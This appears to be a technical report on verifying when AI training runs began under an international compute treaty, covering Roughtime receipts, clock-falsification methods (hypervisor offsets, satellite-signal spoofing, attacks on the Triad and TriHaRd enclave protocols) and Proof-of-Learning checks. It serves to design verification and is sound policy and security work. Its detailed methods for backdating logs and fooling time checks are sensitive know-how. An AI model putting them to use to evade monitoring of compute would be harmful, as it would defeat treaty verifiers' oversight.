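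Someone who controls the network can delay messages, although delay can't make an honest server sign a false time. Malhotra and colleagues say that no protocol can prevent such delays, but a client can limit the damage by discarding any reply that takes too long. If it accepts a maximum round trip of 4 seconds, delay can shift its estimate of the time by at most 2 seconds.

Servers that tell the same lie don't contradict each other, so the test can't expose them. Suppose a list has ten servers and one government secretly controls four. A client that picks three at random has a chance of

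$$\frac{4}{10} \times \frac{3}{9} \times \frac{2}{8} = \frac{1}{30}$$

of picking only controlled ones. For a phone or a web browser that wants the right time, those odds are good, especially as it can make another selection the next day.

Under a treaty, the operator running the client may want the wrong time, a case Roughtime's designers had no reason to consider. To forge a record on 20 January, an operator would choose servers whose owners had agreed to sign 15 December, rather than picking servers at random, and it would never file a malfeasance report against them. No other client would see those replies. The verifier therefore has to run its own clients, and the treaty has to specify which servers an operator uses for its official records.

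A thief who steals a delegated key can sign any time within the key's validity period, as with a stolen timestamp authority's key. Ladd and Dansarie note that this remains true after the key has expired. A server's owner could reduce the risk by using a new key every day and erasing the old one at midnight, though outsiders would have to trust that the owner had erased it. If the old keys were erased, a thief who broke in on 20 January would find only that day's key.

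Short-lived keys don't help if a government compels the server's owner to cooperate. The certificate for a delegated key states when the key is valid but not when the owner signed the certificate. In January the owner could create a new key, certify it for the previous December and use it to sign a December time. Replies that other clients received in December might show that the server was using a different key then, but this wouldn't be conclusive because a server with several machines may have several keys at once. Ladd and Dansarie's defence against a compromised key is to query multiple servers, which works against a government only if some of the servers are outside its reach.

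### Using a reply as a timestamp

So far the nonce has been a random number, but a logging program can also compute it from a log checkpoint:

$$\text{nonce}_1 = H(\text{checkpoint} \,\|\, \text{blind})$$

The server signs a value that depends on this nonce, so the checkpoint must have existed before the server signed. If the server was honest, it signed no later than $\text{MIDP} + \text{RADI}$. The reply then serves the same purpose as an RFC 3161 token, even if the server's operator doesn't know about this use.

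The value $\text{blind}$ is a secret random string that prevents guessing, like the random number operators add to a short record before hashing it. Malhotra and colleagues recommend using a blind in timestamping applications because nonces travel unencrypted.

If the client extends the chain to two more servers, their replies also cover the checkpoint, because each nonce depends on the previous reply. One commitment thus yields latest-time bounds from three servers. If the verifier assumes that at most one of the three is dishonest, it can use the second-earliest bound, as with the witnesses described earlier. The ordering test adds a check that separate timestamp tokens don't provide. If the operator queries an honest server on 20 January and then a corrupt one that signs 15 December, the second reply has an earlier date than the first, even though its nonce depends on the first.

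The operator could reverse the order and query the corrupt server first. The chain would then contain a reply dated 15 December followed by one dated 20 January, which is consistent with a client that paused for 36 days. But the honest server's reply still shows only that the checkpoint existed by 20 January. A treaty could also rule out such pauses by disallowing any chain that took longer than a minute to complete.

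The logging program can also copy each reply into its next entry. The reply's signature is unpredictable, so it works like a beacon value, except that the reader has to trust one server instead of a public service. If the operator logs a reply, writes entries for a minute and then sends the new checkpoint to the servers, those entries have both an earliest and a latest possible time.

The operator must keep this evidence itself, because the protocol doesn't require a server to store its replies. To prove the date years later, it needs:

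- the checkpoint and the blinding value
- every complete request and reply in the chain, and the random values that link them
- the servers' long-term public keys, with evidence that those keys belonged to accepted servers at the time.

The archive has to keep the complete request because the current version of Roughtime hashes the whole packet, including the zeros that pad it to about a kilobyte. The 2022 draft hashed only the nonce, so the archive also has to record which version the server used, or a valid reply may fail verification.

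An operator that queried three servers twice every minute would accumulate about 5 gigabytes of requests and replies a year. More than half of this would be padding, which compresses to almost nothing.

A Roughtime reply contains a signature and a certificate, but it does not prove that the long-term key belonged to a reputable server rather than one the operator invented. Because the servers in use change over time, the verifier should keep a dated copy of every server list the treaty has used, including the public keys. Ladd and Dansarie write that this version of Roughtime will not be secure against quantum computers, so old replies will need renewal like other signed timestamps.

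### The standard and the public servers

The IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved Roughtime for publication as an Experimental RFC and noted that several implementations already existed. Its notice, forwarded by Ira (2026) in *Document Action*, is dated 17 March 2026. Ladd and Dansarie's text was with the IETF's editors by 29 April but had not become a numbered RFC by 26 August, when the IETF's page for an earlier draft, Ladd and Dansarie (2025), still listed the newest version as an active draft.

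Roughtime's "Experimental" label is fairly accurate. Ladd and Dansarie say that engineers still need practical experience with the protocol, including with services that distribute server lists and process malfeasance reports. Ira says that cloud and content delivery companies already use Roughtime widely, and that it is intended to be accurate to about 10 seconds, which is good enough for checking certificates.

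There are few public Roughtime servers, and individuals or small firms run several of them. In April 2026 Tanner Ryan told *proto-roughtime*, the protocol's discussion group, that his server time.txryan.com supported all the IETF drafts up to the approved one. Marcus Dansarie confirmed in January 2026 that roughtime.se was still running with its original key. When he announced it in *New server* (Dansarie, 2019), a Stockholm company hosted it and supplied its time from the company's own UTC time scale. Cloudflare, an American network company, has offered Roughtime since 2018 and replaced its old server in 2024.

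Finding three compatible servers has not always been easy. Weinigel (2022), who set up the servers at the Swedish internet company Netnod, called the mixture of versions there "a bit of a mess" in *Current existing servers and their versions*. One draft had changed the hash algorithm, so clients and servers built for different drafts could not work together. As recently as November 2025, a user asked the discussion group for an up-to-date list (April, 2025, *Up-to-date list of Roughtime servers?*). Someone replied that people at Google had planned to run a server once the protocol was more stable.

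These servers are adequate for trying out the protocol, but their owners have made no commitment to a treaty and could switch them off or change their keys at any time. States that wanted to rely on Roughtime would have to set up their own servers. This would be cheap, but agreeing on who controls the keys would be harder.

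## How an operator can falsify the clocks in its own data centre

Even if the parties agree on honest time servers, the servers' replies reach the activity log through machines that the operator owns. An operator that writes the log with its own software can enter any date without changing its clocks. It has to falsify a clock only when software outside its control takes the date from that clock. Such software might be a logging program from the verifier, a job scheduler also used by employees who aren't involved in the deception, or a protected program whose code both sides have approved.

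### Where the owner can change the time

In *SoK*, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) surveyed the weaknesses of digital clocks and sorted them into 17 kinds, from heating a crystal to jamming a satellite signal. They found that earlier research had concentrated on networks and neglected hardware and operating systems. Many of the attackers in the survey are intruders who must first find a flaw, such as one of the 1,198 vulnerabilities it lists for the Linux kernel between 2018 and 2023. An operator doesn't need a flaw, because it already has administrator rights and physical access to the machines.

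Experimenters have changed a quartz crystal's rate by heating it with a laser. This makes the clock run fast or slow without leaving a digital trace. But the clock drifts gradually rather than jumping to another date, and comparing it with a better clock will reveal the growing difference.

Recent processors don't let software directly overwrite their count of the crystal's ticks. However, many data centres run several virtual machines on each computer under a program called a hypervisor, which can add an offset to the count that a virtual machine reads, or scale it. This feature lets a virtual machine move to another computer without its clock jumping, but an operator can also use it to make the clock show a false date or run at the wrong rate. Software inside the virtual machine can't detect this by itself, but comparing its clock with an outside clock would expose it.

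An administrator can change the operating system's date for the whole machine. Setting the date back is easy to spot if the log also records the seconds since the machine started, because that count keeps rising. A modified operating system can instead give one program a false time and leave every other program's clock right. Soomro, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *Poster Abstract*, altered the time that a test program received and measured an added delay of about a millisecond, small enough to pass for ordinary noise. Records that other programs kept on the same machine would contradict the false timestamps.

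Machines in a data centre typically get the time from a few servers on the site. If the operator changes the time on those servers, the other machines adopt it, so comparing their clocks with one another does not reveal the change. The standard NTP program refuses a correction of more than 1,000 seconds unless the administrator allows it, but an operator falsifying its own clocks can simply allow it. A date set outside the site can reveal the change, such as the date in a new website certificate, a software update or a Roughtime reply.

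The site's servers often get their time from a satellite receiver. Someone nearby can overpower the genuine signal with a stronger false one, or record the genuine signal and replay it late. Nasrullah and Anwar point out that a person with access to the receiver can replace the antenna with a cheap device that generates a false signal. An inspector could detect this with a second receiver on a separate antenna, unless a state that controls the satellites had falsified the signal for everyone. Engineers have also developed ways for a receiver to recognise a false signal, but the alert goes to the receiver's owner, and an operator that had arranged the false signal would ignore it.

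The operator also controls the site's network. It can't alter a signed time message without detection, but it can block the message or delay it until its time is out of date. Blocking is easy to notice because requests go unanswered. The machine must then keep time with its own crystal, and Nasrullah and Anwar write that a cheap one may drift by several minutes a day. That seems high, since the common error of 20 parts per million is less than two seconds a day. A delayed message causes a long round trip, which the machine can detect if it measures the trip correctly.

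### How far a clock can stray between checks

The round trip limits how far delay can mislead a program about the time. Suppose a program sends a request with a fresh nonce, and a reply stating the time $T$ arrives after a round trip $d$. An honest server wrote $T$ after the request left and before the reply arrived. At the moment of arrival, the true time $t$ therefore satisfies

$$T \le t \le T + d$$

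If $T$ is 10:00:00 and $d$ is 0.2 seconds, the true time is between 10:00:00 and 10:00:00.2. With a Roughtime reply, the server's radius widens the range on both sides. If an operator holds the reply for a minute, $d$ increases by a minute and the range gets wider, but it still contains the true time.

All this assumes the local oscillator can be trusted over the interval $d$. If the operator can halt the oscillator's count while holding back the reply, a reply from 15 December could arrive on 20 January with an apparent round trip of 0.2 seconds. The reply would then prove only that the time was no earlier than 15 December, which does not prevent backdating.

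Nasrullah and Anwar cite a proof that a protocol can completely rule out delay only if messages take the shortest path, which the internet doesn't guarantee. As with Roughtime, the program can instead discard slow replies, such as those with a round trip of more than a second.

Between replies, the program relies on its own oscillator. If the oscillator's rate is wrong by at most a fraction $\varphi$, then after a further time $e$ on the local clock

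$$T + (1-\varphi)\,e \;\le\; t \;\le\; T + d + (1+\varphi)\,e$$

The rate error thus adds $\varphi$ times the time since the last check to the uncertainty on each side. With a rate error of 0.1 percent, a round trip of 0.2 seconds and an hour since the last reply, the true time can be at most 3.8 seconds later than the program's estimate, $T + e$.

A clock that runs 0.1 percent slow, 50 times the error of a common cheap crystal, loses 86 seconds a day. In the running example, the operator starts its run on 20 January and needs a record dated 31 December or earlier, so the clock must be at least 20 days behind. Losing 20 days at this rate takes $20 / 0.001 = 20{,}000$ days, so the operator would have had to slow the clock down about 55 years before the run.

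That figure applies only to an error of 0.1 percent, and an owner can make some clocks much less accurate. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne note in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) that the owner of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in many computers, can make its clock run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow. In their own experiment, they slowed a supposedly protected clock by 9.1 percent.

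| Rate error | Loss per day | Time needed to lose 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015% (the tolerance in NTP) | 1.3 seconds | about 3,650 years |
| 0.1% | 86 seconds | about 55 years |
| 9.1% (the experiment) | 2.2 hours | about 220 days |
| 32.5% (the security chip's limit) | 7.8 hours | about 62 days |

With the worst of these clocks, an operator could begin falsifying the time in mid-November, but would have to keep the clock from receiving any outside time for two months. If it received one accurate time reply an hour, even this clock would never be more than about 20 minutes wrong.

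To move work back across the cutoff by weeks, an operator therefore has to set its clocks back in one step, cut the site off from outside time, or write the log afterwards. Setting the clocks back in one step leaves awkward traces. If the operator sets every clock back 36 days on 20 January, the site goes through the same 36 dates twice, and the operator has to delete the cluster's earlier records for those dates. The run ends on 13 June by the true calendar and on 8 May by the site's. When the operator corrects the clocks, the log skips 36 days.

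Isolation is easier to excuse, since operators have good security reasons to keep sensitive machines off the internet. An operator that writes the log later avoids both problems, because it can invent the entries even if every clock on the site is right.

### Why a trusted execution environment does not settle the matter

A trusted execution environment seems to solve this problem. This processor feature prevents the machine's owner from reading a program's memory or changing it unnoticed. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program, which a verifier in another country can check. The two sides could agree on a logging program and have it sign every entry inside such an environment.

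But the operator still decides when the program runs and carries every message to and from it, including replies from a time server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, explains that the hypervisor still schedules the protected machine and handles its input and output.

The clock may also lie outside the protection. Intel's older system, SGX, protects single programs, called enclaves. Intel provided a function that gave enclaves trusted time, but deprecated it in 2020. In the current version, an enclave can read the processor's tick counter directly, and the operator can't alter the counter while the enclave is running. But the operator can interrupt the enclave, change the counter and let the enclave resume.

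### Triad and its weakness

Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer published a protocol called Triad in 2023 to deal with such interruptions. Enclaves on several machines form a cluster. Each one counts ticks and uses exchanges with an outside time server to work out how many make a second. The processor notifies an enclave after each interruption. The enclave then treats its own time as suspect and requests the time from the others, contacting the time server only if none of them responds. An enclave adopts another's time only if it is later than its own, so that time never runs backwards.

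Triad's creators had not tested it against an attacker, but Bettinger and colleagues did. They couldn't obtain the original code, so they wrote their own version from the published description, which did not fully specify the calibration. They ran three enclaves and the time server on one 32-core machine, with one enclave under the attacker's control. Even without an attack, the clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, seven times NTP's tolerance.

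The attack exploited the way the enclave calibrates its clock. In this version, the enclave sends the time server some requests to answer immediately and others to answer after exactly one second, and it uses the difference in ticks to measure one second. The attacker delayed the one-second replies by a tenth of a second. The enclave then counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second, so its clock ran at $1/1.1$ of the correct speed and lost 91 milliseconds every second. When the attacker delayed the immediate replies instead, the clock gained 113 milliseconds every second. Encryption did not help, because the attacker only had to delay messages.

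The fast clock also corrupted the two honest machines. They stayed close to the right time for the first 104 seconds, while interruptions were rare. When the experimenters began to interrupt them often, their clocks jumped forward to the false time after an interruption, because it was later than their own. An honest machine that has jumped can pass the false time on to others, and the protocol doesn't limit how far ahead their clocks can move. A slow clock did not spread its error, because honest machines ignore times earlier than their own.

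Under a treaty, the fast attack would help an operator postdate work. At 113 milliseconds a second, a cluster's clocks gain 2.7 hours a day, so they are a full day ahead after nine days. An operator that had used up its compute budget for the first quarter could then record work done on 31 March as April's. To backdate work, an operator would want slow clocks. In its own data centre it could slow every machine itself, so the slowdown wouldn't need to spread between them.

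### TriHaRd

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the protocol so that enclaves compare their clocks but never adopt each other's time. Calibration takes about 100 seconds instead of one, so a delay of a tenth of a second matters much less. If nothing has interrupted an enclave for 1.5 seconds, it marks its own time as suspect and checks again, so an attacker can't keep a false clock in use by leaving the enclave undisturbed.

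A dishonest host can delay the other enclaves' replies so that a slow clock seems to agree with them. TriHaRd therefore requires the other enclaves to check that clock against their own as well. In a cluster of $2f + 1$ machines, an enclave may give out the time only if its clock agrees with the time server and with $f$ other enclaves, which means one other enclave in a cluster of three.

On separate cloud machines with no attacker, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within a millisecond of the correct time, while Triad's drifted by tens of milliseconds or by seconds. The researchers then attacked one of three enclaves on a single server. They could make its clock wrong by at most 130 microseconds without detection, and the enclave could supply timestamps only 60 percent of the time, compared with 99.98 percent for the other two. Under the same conditions, the attacked Triad clock lost 93 milliseconds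 every second. When the researchers tried to make a TriHaRd clock run fast, the checks always eventually stopped it from supplying timestamps.

These results are good, but they come from small clusters, and the attack ran only on the single server. A larger problem for a treaty is that TriHaRd assumes an attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. A dishonest operator that owns the whole data centre controls all of them, so it could slow every clock together and delay the time server's replies to match. The protocol would be useful again if more than half of the enclaves ran in other parties' data centres, but the log's date would then also depend on those parties.

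Bettinger and colleagues also assume that an attacker wants the time service to stay available, because customers would notice an outage. An operator bound by a treaty might welcome an outage and blame it on maintenance. The verifier would have to treat a period without valid time as a gap in the evidence, just like a missing timestamp.

### What Intel, AMD and Nvidia now protect

Newer Intel and AMD server processors protect an entire virtual machine and give it a tick counter that the hypervisor can't secretly change. In Intel's system, TDX, the processor reports an error if the hypervisor has shifted the counter. According to Intel's security specification for Linux, the count is guaranteed never to go backwards but does not necessarily match real time. Intel recommends getting the date from a remote server whose replies the virtual machine can authenticate.

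Without such a server, Linux takes the date from a clock outside TDX's protection. Elena Reshetova, an Intel engineer, wrote that the developers wanted to disable that clock too, but the virtual machine would then have had no date. A verifier that relies on TDX should therefore confirm that the logging program gets its date from an approved server.

AMD's equivalent is called Secure TSC. Dadhania (2023) said in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* that it could prevent a hypervisor from making time run backwards or far too fast. Juffinger, Neela and Gruss tested this on an AMD server processor in *Not So Secure TSC*. They repeatedly lowered the hypervisor's counter from 10.1 trillion ticks to 2.0 trillion, which did not affect the protected machine's reading. The hypervisor can choose the rate of the protected machine's counter when it starts the machine, but not afterwards. A change to Linux,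 *x86/sev*, makes a protected machine stop if the hypervisor intercepts its clock readings.

Nvidia introduced a protected mode for its AI chips with the H100. In this mode, the chip works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. A logging program in that virtual machine still depends on the processor's counter and on an outside source for the date.

A protected counter is an improvement because it keeps running while the operator holds back a reply. If a reply from 15 December arrived on 20 January, the program would measure a round trip of 36 days and reject the reply. With regular replies from an honest server, the program could keep the error in its entries' dates to the server's margin of error plus a second or so, even if the operator controlled all the other software on the machine.

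An operator could still erase log entries by restoring an older copy of the disk. Intel's specification warns that the usual methods of protecting Linux storage don't prevent this. Restoring a week-old copy would erase a week of properly signed entries, and only a log checkpoint kept outside the site would show that they had existed.

An operator can also falsify a clock through firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a trusted time function for small devices with RISC-V processors. The function reads a register that any firmware at the highest privilege level can set to an arbitrary value. A machine's owner usually installs its firmware, so on such a device the verifier would also have to check the firmware.

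Physical attacks are the biggest gap. Researchers showed that someone with access to the motherboard could break the protection of AMD's virtual machines, and AMD planned no fix. Its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the attack is outside the threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. That is reasonable for cloud customers, who mainly fear a rogue administrator or an intruder. Under a treaty, however, the suspect owns the motherboard and may have help from a state laboratory.

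### Is an on-site clock only the operator's claim?

The case against relying on the site's own clocks has four premises:

1. Every date in the log comes from a clock on the site or from an outside message that passes through the operator's equipment.
2. The operator can alter the clocks, hold back the messages, or ignore both and write the log later.
3. The resulting false entry can be identical to one that an honest operator would have made.
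4. The verifier has no evidence apart from the log.

If all four premises are true, the date is only as reliable as the operator's word. A treaty can give the verifier other evidence by requiring the operator to send out checkpoints during the work. Supporters of sealed hardware could instead make the second premise false by building a clock that the operator can't alter.

Such a clock might consist of an oscillator, a battery and a signing key in a case that erases the key if anyone opens it. Banks already keep keys in such modules. An inspector would set the clock and seal it, and the logging program would send it hashes, which it would sign together with the time. If the clock drifted by 20 parts per million, it would be wrong by about ten and a half minutes after a year without correction. That error is far too small to move a run by weeks, but it would matter for a record made just before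 midnight on the last day.

Nasrullah and Anwar propose something similar inside the processor. Their design has a tick counter that no software can write to, and a separate processor that keeps the time synchronised outside the control of ordinary software. They have not built it, and it is meant to protect against tampering by software, not against an owner who can physically modify the hardware. Firmware would still control which programs may read the counter and how precisely.

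A sealed clock would stop the operator from stepping the clock, making it drift slowly, or writing the log later and obtaining an old date for it. However, if the operator extracts the key without leaving a mark, it can sign any date, as could someone who had stolen a timestamp authority's key. The operator would have months to attempt this on its own premises. Using modules from two rival countries would make forgery harder, because a forger would have to break both. The verifier could also collect modules at random and take them apart.

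The reply therefore succeeds if the seal holds, but the clock in the operator's building is then the verifier's, and trust in the date depends on the clock's makers and inspectors. On a site with a network connection, it would be simpler to send the hashes to an outside server, which needs no seal. A sealed clock would be most useful on a site that has to stay offline for security reasons.

When such a site reconnects, the verifier can compare the sealed clock with outside time. A difference of more than a few minutes would show that something was wrong. Agreement would be strong evidence that the clock had been right throughout, but not proof, because someone could have slowed it down and later sped it up by the same amount. Changing its speed by 0.1 percent in this way would shift a record by no more than about 22 minutes during a month offline.

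## Dating a training run

Receipts issued promptly from outside the data centre can date a log entry to within minutes, even if the operator changes its own clocks. But a large training run lasts for months and produces millions of log entries, so a verifier that trusts the date of every entry still has to decide which one marks the start of the run.

### What counts as the start

Before training a large model, developers usually test the design on smaller ones, prepare the data, generate random initial weights and begin with part of the cluster. An operator that needs an early date will choose the earliest of these events as the start of the run. A treaty would do better to date the run from the first training step, because each step produces weights that someone else can later reproduce.

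In one step, the software runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - \eta \, \nabla L(W_i, D_i)$$

Here $W_i$ is the full set of weights before the step, $D_i$ is the batch, $L$ measures the error, the gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weights after each step depend on all earlier steps, much as an entry in a hash chain depends on all earlier entries.

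If a machine fails and the software restarts from weights saved an hour earlier, few people would call that a new run. But developers also train finished models for weeks on new data, and an operator could describe that as either one run or two.

An operator could evade a compute limit by reporting a run of 5e26 FLOP as six shorter ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. Shavit (2023) warns of this trick in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes that governments monitor large training runs through the chips. He suggests requiring every run to generate its initial weights from a short seed with a known pseudorandom generator. A verifier can then regenerate the initial weights and confirm that no earlier training went into them.

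*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) allows a run to start from an existing model but requires a "chain of trust", in which the evidence for the new run comes with previously published evidence for the old one. The verifier can then add up the computation back to random weights. The risk of rejecting honest evidence grows with the length of the chain. If the check accepts honest evidence for a single run 99 percent of the time, it accepts an honest chain of six runs only about 94 percent of the time.

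To gain an exemption, an operator would instead join separate runs together. In March 2028 it could take a model from 2027, train it with another 5e26 FLOP and describe this as the old run resumed. Adding up the computation doesn't prevent this, because the first training step did take place before the cutoff. The treaty would have to exempt only the training described in a plan that the operator committed before the cutoff. The plan would have to specify the model's design, the data, the total computation and an end date, and any training beyond it would count as a new run.

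### A commitment at the start

Shavit calls the full record of a run its training transcript. It contains the settings (including the random seed), the data in the order the model received them, and the weights saved during training. Shavit suggests that the operator commit to the settings and data order before training begins. At that point the operator doesn't know what weights the training will produce, so it can't choose settings and data to fit a false history of them.

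He admits that this is difficult for online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during training. An operator could instead commit at the start to the program that generates the data, and then to each day's data on the day it is generated.

The seed also allows a stricter check of the initial weights. Jia and colleagues worry about a thief who takes someone else's finished model, trains it for a few more steps and claims that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. They test whether each layer's initial weights fit the distribution the trainer claims to have drawn them from. With the seed, the verifier can instead reproduce every initial weight.

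If the seed depends on both the plan and a beacon value, the initial weights can't be older than that value:

$$\text{seed} = H(\text{plan} \,\|\, \text{beacon value})$$

This makes it harder to pass off old work as new progress, although an operator can still backdate the start of a run because past beacon values are public. Suppose an operator has a model from 2026 and presents its weights on 31 December 2027 as the early results of a run declared two weeks earlier. The operator would have to show training steps leading from the seeded weights to the old model's weights, but the old model was trained from a different starting point.

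The operator could also shuffle the data with a new beacon value every day. It would commit to the data set and the shuffling rule at the start, but nobody would know the order of each day's batches until that day. If the hash of the resulting weights reaches the verifier the same night, the operator must have done that day's training on that day. This would be particularly useful for quarterly compute budgets, because it prevents an operator from doing work in March and recording it as April's.

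### Saved weights during the run

Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning mainly to settle disputes about who trained a model. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and logs the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. After training, the trainer encrypts this evidence so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes or timestamps it. To check the evidence, the verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next $k$ steps and compares the result with the next saved set.

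The timestamp protects against a thief who copies the evidence and claims to have published it first, so it only has to be earlier than the thief's. Under a treaty, nobody disputes who trained the model, but the timestamp has to be earlier than the cutoff. An operator that starts its run on 20 January, after the cutoff, can still produce flawless evidence of training because it did the training. A verifier who repeats the steps can confirm that the training happened, but not when.

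Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, distinguish two purposes of the evidence. It should show that each training step is genuine and establish precedence, meaning that someone who obtains the final weights can't construct a valid history for them with less computation than training takes. Whether precedence holds depends on unsolved problems in learning theory. The researchers also show that a forger could pass the original checks using a fraction of the computation honest training requires, and conclude that nobody can currently prove such checks secure.

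As a fallback, Fang and colleagues suggest relying more on commitments. They stress that the trainer should have the evidence, or its signature, timestamped on submission. They also want the trainer to commit to the data, so that a forger has to invent all of the data before submitting anything, rather than waiting to see which steps the verifier will check. They think the trainer doesn't need to publish the data, since a hash is just as binding.

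Shavit's problem is closer to verifying a treaty. The suspect already knows the model's true history and may spend more on constructing a false one than the original run cost. Shavit leaves open how to design a test that could withstand this. Receipts issued promptly make forgery harder, because the forger can't change a hash that the verifier has already received, however much they spend.

The operator should send out the hash of each set of weights as soon as it is saved, rather than sending all the hashes at the end. The saved data should include the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past gradients. Without that state, a verifier usually can't resume training from that point.

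### How far the run should be by the cutoff

Shavit puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 1e15 operations a second. The running example assumes 4e14 useful operations, or 40 percent of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The cluster's speed is then

$$100{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14} = 4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

which is why 5e26 FLOP takes about 145 days. A run that began at 00:00 on 15 December would have been going for 17 days by the cutoff:

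$$17 \times 86{,}400 \times 4 \times 10^{19} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is about 12 percent of the total, so the operator should be able to show weights from around that stage, with a receipt for their hash dated before 1 January. An operator that started on 20 January would not have such weights until 6 February.

The verifier can estimate the amount of computation used in training, though nobody can read it directly from the weights. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. If the model has a trillion parameters, 5.9e25 FLOP corresponds to about 9.8 trillion tokens. The verifier can count the parameters in the saved weights and the tokens in the logged batches, then check a sample of the steps to see whether the operator carried them out.

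The number of chips limits how much computation an operator can do in a given time. Even at peak speed, 100,000 H100s can do at most 1.5e26 FLOP in 17 days. If the operator had only 10,000 of them in December, it could have finished at most 3 percent of the run, so a claim of 12 percent would be false whatever the log contained.

An operator might send the hash of random numbers in December and claim they are saved weights. But it would have to reveal those numbers later, and repeating the preceding training steps would produce entirely different numbers.

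### Re-running a sample

A verifier that repeats training steps rarely gets exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. *PoLO* (2025) describes a variant of Proof-of-Learning in which the verifier retrains a segment and compares only the hash of the result. One different digit changes the hash completely, so this works only if the verifier reproduces the weights exactly. Otherwise the operator has to reveal the weights behind the hash, and the verifier has to accept small differences between those weights and its own.

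The allowance has to be wide enough for the rounding errors in honest training runs but too narrow for a forger to exploit. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets it by running the same training on different chips and measuring how far the gradients differ. With the training set-up held fixed, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest results. It required extra computation equal to 14.3 percent of that used for training.

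The tests involved further training of existing models, which is much smaller than the run in the example. In the system tested, the model's owner publishes the task in advance, and the outside company that does the training commits to the saved weights only after it has finished. For a 145-day run, this would leave no evidence of progress in December.

If the operator in the running example saves the weights and the optimiser's state every hour, it will have 408 segments by the cutoff. For a model with a trillion parameters, each copy takes up about 14 terabytes, and all the copies together take up 5.7 petabytes. Repeating one segment takes 1.4e23 FLOP, or about 100 hours on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips. Repeating ten segments would take six weeks on that cluster, or about four days on 10,000 chips.

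A random sample of ten segments is probably enough to date a training run. If the operator had invented half of the segments, the sample would miss all the invented ones only about one time in a thousand. An operator that had invented only a few would still have done most of the training before the cutoff.

The verifier has to choose the segments at random after the operator has committed to all of them. Jia and colleagues proposed checking the largest changes in the weights, where they expected forgeries to appear, but Fang and colleagues point out that a forger can then decide which steps the verifier examines. Shavit adds that a verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as he notes nuclear inspectors do, so that the operator has to commit without knowing all the tests.

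An operator with an older model might still try to forge a path from the seeded weights to the old model's weights. Comparing the new model with the operator's earlier ones could help detect this. Fang and colleagues repeatedly trained the same small image model on the same data, changing only the randomness. The final weight vectors were about 55 units long and, on average, about 71 units apart. Because independent runs end far apart, a "new" model very close to an old one would be suspicious. The verifier would also have to check for reordered neurons, since an operator could reorder them to disguise the similarity without changing the model's behaviour.

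### Recording every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid the storage problem by checking steps during training. They developed their system so that researchers could trust each other's published results without repeating the training.

The software adds an entry to a signed hash chain for every weight update. The entry contains a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimiser's state, and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. To make a fingerprint, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random vectors, which reduces them to far fewer numbers, and hashes the result. To keep the fingerprint unchanged, a forger has to alter many weights at once, and repeating the step is then likely to expose the change.

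The software repeats a random 1 percent of the updates shortly after they happen and records whether the results match. If repeating a false update always exposed it, an operator who falsified 500 updates would escape detection with probability $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7 percent. In tests at this rate, the system almost always detected training data that had been swapped, added or omitted in the amounts that earlier research had found harmful. For a model with two billion parameters on two chips, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory.

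That overhead is modest, but the example's cluster has 50,000 times as many chips. The method also depends on a protected program that signs the entries. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code or modify it without breaking the chain. Their practical version hides the program's secrets by scrambling its code. This may deter a researcher who wants a higher leaderboard rank, but a treaty verifier couldn't assume that a state laboratory would fail to unscramble the code.

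The chain establishes the order of the updates. To date them, the operator would have to send the latest link to the verifier or a timestamp authority at regular intervals. If the recipient held a link from every hour of December, a forger who had broken the protected program could no longer rewrite December's entries in January. The operator could also use a beacon value, published after each batch of entries had left the building, to choose which steps to repeat, so the protected program could not influence the choice.

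### Placeholder runs

An operator can produce evidence of a genuine first step for many training runs with little computation. Suppose that in December 2027 it writes 300 plans for models it might want someday, each to be trained with 5e26 FLOP. The seeds determine the initial weights, so the operator doesn't have to generate the weights, and it can hash all the plans in well under a second. It could also carry out the first training step of each plan in a few minutes of computing. In June 2028 it chooses one of the plans and starts training in earnest.

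The operator's records are true and received on time. The rules against selective disclosure, which require one official log and the opening of every commitment, would reveal all 300 plans. But the plans don't contradict each other, so the operator could claim it always meant to carry out all of them. A treaty that exempts every run with a valid start record would therefore exempt 300 runs.

A rule that asks for progress solves most of this problem, because computing power spent on one placeholder is not available for another. Let $F$ be the cluster's speed, $T$ the time available before the cutoff, $S$ the declared size of each run and $p$ the share that the operator must have completed. The number of runs that can qualify is at most

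$$N = \frac{F \, T}{p \, S}$$

| Share required by the cutoff | Time for one run on the whole cluster | Runs that could qualify in 17 days | Runs that could qualify in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost none | Hundreds or more | Hundreds or more |
| 1% | 35 hours | 11 | 252 |
| 10% | 14.5 days | 1 | 25 |

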